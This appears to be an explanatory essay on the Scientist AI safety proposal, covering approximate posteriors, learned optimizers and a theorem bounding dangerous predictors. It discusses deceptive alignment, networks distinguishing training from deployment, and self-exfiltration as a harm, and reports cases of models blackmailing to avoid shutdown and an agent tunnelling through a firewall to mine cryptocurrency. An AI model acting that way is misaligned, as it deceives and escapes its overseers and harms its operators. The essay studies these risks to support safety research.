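The bias can still do harm even though these experiments identify its source. A vendor who sold replacement disks could set the starting value, which most engineers regard as a technical detail, to 0.6 in every copy of the program. Each customer's copy would then report 0.75. The vendor's interest would have influenced the result, but an audit of only the objective and the prior would miss it, because the objective would contain no preference and the prior would be even.

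Bengio and colleagues would avoid this case, at least in principle. Their objective compares the Predictor with the posterior separately on each query, so the question "is the first disk faulty?" has its own target of 0.5. But they require a single minimum over all possible predictors, and a real network can represent only some of them. If it cannot represent the posterior, two lopsided predictors might be equally good among those it can represent.

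### How overconfident approximate posteriors are

The most common error in approximate posteriors is overconfidence. Researchers measure it with credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the unknown quantity with a stated probability under the belief distribution. They take many cases where they know the truth and count how often the interval contains it. If 95% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time, the posteriors are overconfident.

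*Bend to Mend* (2025) explains how the mean-field family causes this. When a program ignores the correlation between two unknowns, it treats each as if the other were fixed, so it understates how much each could vary. For two normally distributed unknowns with a correlation of 0.9, it reports only 19% of the true variance. Its 95% intervals would contain the true value about 61% of the time.

Neural networks that output posteriors directly can be overconfident as well. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) benchmarked several methods for inferring a simulator's settings from its output, and every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Ensembles of five networks consistently had higher coverage than the average single network. Ensembling is therefore a useful precaution, but coverage may still be too low.

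A coverage test can reveal that a belief is too narrow, but passing it doesn't confirm that the belief used the evidence. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) points out that a program that ignored its data and always reported the prior would pass perfectly. So would a program that reported a 0.2 chance of server failure every morning, since the server fails on 20% of nights.

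Overconfidence makes a program underestimate the risk of rare accidents, which usually lie in the tails of a distribution, even though it narrows intervals on both sides and so doesn't look like a preference. Suppose the server's cooling system fails if the temperature rises more than two standard deviations above its expected value, which has a true probability of about 2.3%. A program that reports only 19% of the variance would put the probability at about two in a million. It would underestimate every hazard of this sort, although nobody put a preference for danger into its objective.

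## Whether training toward a posterior can produce a system with goals

An objective determines which networks training favors, but not how those networks compute their answers. Two networks that both output a 0.429 chance of server failure get the same score, even if one has memorized a table of past mornings and the other simulates the server, or if one of them is pursuing a goal. A network trained to reduce its divergence from the posterior might therefore have a goal about the world, even though the divergence doesn't contain one.

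### Optimizers inside the network

The standard statement of this worry is *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective inside the system. Training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Engineers choose the training objective but don't write the one inside the network, and many internal objectives can lead to the same answers on the training data.

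Millidge noted that the best way to give correct answers may be to search internally. A network that predicts a chess master's next move probably does better if it looks for good moves, and one general search procedure could be easier to learn than a separate rule for each kind of question. Such a search is harmless as long as it is used only for prediction. Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a network has some other goal, understands that it is in training, and gives accurate answers so that training won't change that goal. After release, the network could start giving answers that serve its goal.

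Deceptive networks may be uncommon among predictors. A deceptive network has to work out the right probability, as an honest one does, and also work out that reporting it would be useful. Training for accuracy doesn't reward the extra step, and penalizes it only if it uses capacity that the network needs for its predictions.

A network that matched the posterior on every query could not act on a hidden goal through its answers, because the posterior would already fix all of them. Real networks fall short of this, and a tiny average error can conceal a serious one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that questions about harm carry 1% of the weight in training. A network answers everything perfectly except one harm question in a hundred, where it reports 0.01 instead of 0.05. Its average KL divergence from the posterior is

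0.01 × 0.01 × 0.0247 = 0.0000025

A network that output 0.501 instead of 0.5 on every question would have a divergence of 0.0000020. The network with the rare large errors has almost the same score, but its errors could lead the guardrail to treat cutting off all users as harmless.

Because the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, a deceptive network would need to have its whole strategy in its weights already, along with some way to tell training from use. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While the models processed one sentence of a text, researchers either switched off part of their internal activity, as engineers sometimes do in training, or added random noise to it, as they sometimes do in use. All the models could easily identify the affected sentence when asked, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from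 examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of interference. This suggests that a signal distinguishing training from use may be available to models, but it doesn't show that any model uses one to behave differently.

### Counting dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues try to limit how often training produces a Predictor that would do serious harm, whatever its internal workings. They don't claim that inner optimizers cannot form.

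Someone first has to specify a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Both probabilities come from the posterior. For example, if H has a probability of 0.001 when the system never answers and the limit is 1, a Predictor is dangerous when its answers would raise that probability above about 0.0027.

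Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same score on the training objective. Their theorem says that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. The following numbers are invented, and we can suppose that no other training step has a higher enrichment:

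| Loss band | Dangerous per 10 million before training | Dangerous per 10 million now | Enrichment | Chance that training is now in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 100 | 500 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Low | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |

The chance of a dangerous Predictor is 172 per 10 million, or 0.000017, which is the average of the present shares weighted by the last column. R_shell is 100 per 10 million, from the middle band, and C_bad is 100, from the low band, so the bound, C_bad × R_shell, is 0.001. No band's present share can exceed this bound, so their weighted average can't either. The bound is about 58 times the true figure here because it combines the worst share and the worst enrichment from different bands.

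Whether the bound is reassuring depends on the size of the two numbers. These are also invented:

| R_shell | C_bad | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion | 10 |

A bound of one in a billion would be very reassuring. A bound of one in 1,000 would be less so for a catastrophe, because a hundred independent training runs could then have up to a 10% chance of producing at least one dangerous Predictor. The bounds in the last two rows add no information, because every probability is at most 1.

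The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. With a single band whose dangerous share is one in a million, a C_bad of one million would satisfy the theorem even if training always produced a dangerous Predictor. The safety argument therefore depends on the two numbers being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

### Why the numbers might be small

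The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. Suppose this harm requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

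This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters a great deal, because a network that had learned one wrong rule, such as "flattering messages are safe", might make all 10,000 errors as a result. If one network in a million learned the rule, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million, however many messages the harm required.

An appendix to the paper has a geometric version of the argument. Imagine that a Predictor can err in d independent directions, that every way of spreading a fixed amount of error among them is equally likely, and that only m of the directions contribute to the harm. On average, a fraction m/d of the error falls in the harmful directions. The probability that a larger fraction v falls there is at most

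exp[−(d/2) × KL(m/d||v)]

where the KL divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities of "yes". The printed formula has m/d and v the other way round, which makes dangerous Predictors look rarer than they are. Suppose that 2 of 200 directions are harmful and that danger requires a tenth of the error to fall in them. The printed formula gives a limit of about 5 in 10 million, but the exact probability is about 3 in 100,000. With the order corrected, the limit is 8 in 10,000.

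The mistake doesn't undermine the general idea, because with 100 harmful directions out of 10,000, the corrected limit is e⁻³⁵⁷, which is negligible. But the comparison shows that the protection comes from the number of independent directions. Bengio and colleagues take this to be roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomical, and note that it could be smaller. The number of directions that matter could be far smaller, because a network uses the same weights to answer every query and so can't vary its answers independently.

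The full version of the bound adds three terms to the exponent. They measure how far training can home in on dangerous Predictors by accident, how much the random starting networks favor them, and how many different patterns of error would cause the harm. If these terms totaled 40, the bound would be e⁻³¹⁷ with 10,000 directions. With 200 directions it would be e³³, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

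Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. Training could still favor them by accident if they shared some feature that affects how networks learn. For example, gradient descent might easily learn the rule "flattering messages are safe" because the rule is simple and usually right. Removing the reward for harm would not make that rule harder to learn.

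To test the argument, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from different random starts and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The low-loss bands, where a useful Predictor would end up, are especially hard to check. Untrained random networks almost never predict well enough to fall in these bands, so researchers can't simply generate a large sample there and count the dangerous ones.

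### What the argument leaves out

The inequality is proved, but the claims that make it reassuring are not. Bengio and colleagues conjecture that R_shell is small and give a structural argument for this, but they haven't established it for any specific danger. For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, they offer a simpler result about the limit of training. As a Predictor approaches the posterior, the safety of its guarded deployment approaches that of the posterior's guarded deployment. This result doesn't depend on R_shell or C_bad, but it doesn't cover a network whose training stops early.

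Both results also assume that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail over a long period. The guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose its threshold is 1 and each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.01. It would approve every answer, but if the effects added up, 1,000 answers would raise the probability of H from 0.001 to 0.96, even without an inner optimizer. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that this doesn't happen, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

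Contextualization still has no finished algorithm. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, interactions among several Predictors, or people who use an honest Predictor to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would limit such misuse by restricting access and refusing questions about how an agent would behave. Otherwise, someone could obtain a recipe by asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position.

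The Scientist AI design only partly addresses hidden knowledge. A network might compute internally that a disk is failing while its answer puts the risk of failure at 0.2. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge". In the Scientist AI design, the generator writes out the statements behind a prediction, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. Training penalizes an explanation whose stated probabilities don't support its conclusion, so a false answer would need a consistent set of false reasons. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in sentences, and that an inner optimizer could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. For that case they rely on the claim that such Predictors are rare.

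### Strategic agents inside an exact posterior

Even a perfectly computed posterior might be unsafe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made this argument about the universal prior, which assigns probabilities to computer programs and halves the probability for each extra bit of length. A Bayesian who uses it makes predictions by averaging over all the programs that reproduce the data so far. Some short programs simulate universes, and some of those universes might contain intelligent beings. These beings could realize that someone elsewhere was relying on the universal prior, and make their program's output match the data until an important decision came up, then change the output to serve their own ends.

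This problem does not come from training error, so a small C_bad would not help. The theorem can't reveal it either, because the theorem's definition of a dangerous Predictor is based on the posterior.

The beings' influence would depend on the length of their program. For the script's proposal to cut off all users, an ordinary theory predicts that the probability of harm would rise from 0.01 to 0.05, while a program under the beings' control predicts that it would stay at 0.01. Both fit the records perfectly, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths. If the beings' program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the ordinary theory's weight, which is too little to make a practical difference. The program would need about 58% of the posterior to get the proposal past a guardrail with a threshold of 1. It would have that much if it were half a bit shorter than the ordinary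 theory. Many longer programs could also reach that share together.

Nobody knows whether a program that simulates a universe and specifies which part of it to read as output is longer than a theory that describes our world directly. Simulating the universe and locating the output add to the program's length, but the direct theory also has to specify our laws of physics and our place in the world.

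Bengio and colleagues reply that people could find a hidden malicious agent by asking for explanations, and that the guardrail would become more cautious. These replies work for a saboteur inside the world that the theory describes, since the theory would predict the sabotage. They work less well for Christiano's beings, who choose what their theory predicts and would choose a low probability of harm.

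Bengio and colleagues also require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that was already at work in the past. This might help more, because a theory then can't change its laws on the day of release. But a single law could contain a condition that has never been met, such as someone relying on the Predictor. Their remaining defense is that they expect mechanisms capable of sustaining a difficult, harmful plan to occupy only a small part of the space of theories, which is a claim about the prior that they don't prove.

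### Prediction-trained and reward-trained models

Language models offer some evidence about whether training for prediction produces fewer goals than training for reward. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained only to predict text with the same models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper used two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, and tested how well each version predicted text from nine collections.

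The reward-trained versions were consistently worse at prediction, even on chat transcripts similar to those used to train them. Further training on each collection didn't close the gap. One would expect this from KL-regularized reward maximization, because its target differs from the reference distribution.

The reward-trained models were much better at predicting their own text. When they continued something they had written, their most likely next word or word fragment had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the prediction-trained models. In a sample of 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared, on average, in 60% of a reward-trained model's answers, almost twice the figure for the prediction-trained model. The reward-trained models' answers to a prompt tended to use the same phrases in the same order,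 with different wording in between.

Li and colleagues interpret these phrases as an implicit blueprint. They also tried to read up to three words or fragments beyond the next one from the models' internal activity, and succeeded more often with the reward-trained models. They argue that an agent has to make its own future predictable in order to plan, whereas a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty in its data, so a model of fixed size can't be ideal for both.

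However, the experiment measured predictability rather than goals, and a program that always recited the same paragraph would be perfectly predictable without planning anything. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by making the two kinds of model about equally varied in their wording, and the reward-trained model was still more confident about its own text. Their results support the narrower claim that training for reward makes a model settle more firmly on one course of text. They don't show whether the prediction-trained models had fewer goals, and the models were small and weak by the standards of 2026.

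LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* builds on this work to argue that learning to imitate people gives a system the beginnings of unintended goals and that reinforcement learning strengthens them. Its more recent examples are about behavior. In an Anthropic experiment, models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 controlled an email account at a fictional company. According to LawZero, all of them used blackmail when threatened with shutdown, although Claude stopped when told to put ethical principles first. In a December 2025 preprint, researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents opened a connection through the company's firewall and used its processors to mine cryptocurrency.

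In these cases, models did harmful things that nobody asked for, but they had been trained on both prediction and reward, so the cases don't separate the effects of the two. LawZero acknowledges that such studies often can't identify where the behavior comes from. A better test would put the same network in the same situation before and after reinforcement learning, with enough supporting software for the earlier version to act.

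Even a clean comparison would be only weak evidence about the Scientist AI. Language models could show goals that they picked up by imitating people. The Predictor would lack those goals because, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, engineers would train it to judge whether statements are true. Language models could also make prediction look safer than it is, since a Predictor meant to surpass human scientists might need more powerful internal search.

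No one appears to have published a large-scale test of a posterior-trained Predictor. The closest experiments are small, such as the five-variable graph test by Deleu and colleagues. Larger tests may follow, since in July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating the main components of the Scientist AI at scale.

### Objections to the plan

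Some critics doubt that a machine can understand the world without acting in it. For example, if servers with new disks fail more often, the new disks may be causing the failures, or operators may be replacing disks in servers that are already having problems. An engineer could find out by replacing disks at random, but a Predictor with a fixed dataset can't run that experiment. Critics also argue that systems free to explore would learn faster, so a cautious laboratory would fall behind.

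Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI would not experiment. If two theories fit the data equally well, it would average their predictions and have no drive to find out which is correct. Bengio and colleagues add that people or the scaffold could run experiments and put the results in a later dataset. If a learned component chose which tools to use, its success should be measured only by whether it improves the approximation of the posterior, not by any effect on the world. Including randomized trials in the data answers the objection that the Predictor could never learn about causes, but it doesn't show that the process would keep up with systems that explore for themselves.

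Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics also doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and worry that it could arrive too late to matter. He asked Bengio why the leading companies weren't investing in it if it could produce more capable systems. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. He said engineers could reuse most of today's techniques and data, and that with so much at stake it would be irrational not to try.

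The mathematics published in the July paper is more conditional than Bengio's description of it in April. He told Wiblin that the conditions were sufficient to guarantee a "vanishingly small probability" of the AI doing something bad of its own accord. The published theorem gives that guarantee only if C_bad × R_shell is vanishingly small, and nobody has measured that product. LawZero also doesn't have the money for a full-scale attempt yet. It had raised about $35 million at the time of the interview, and a Predictor as large as the leading models would cost billions.
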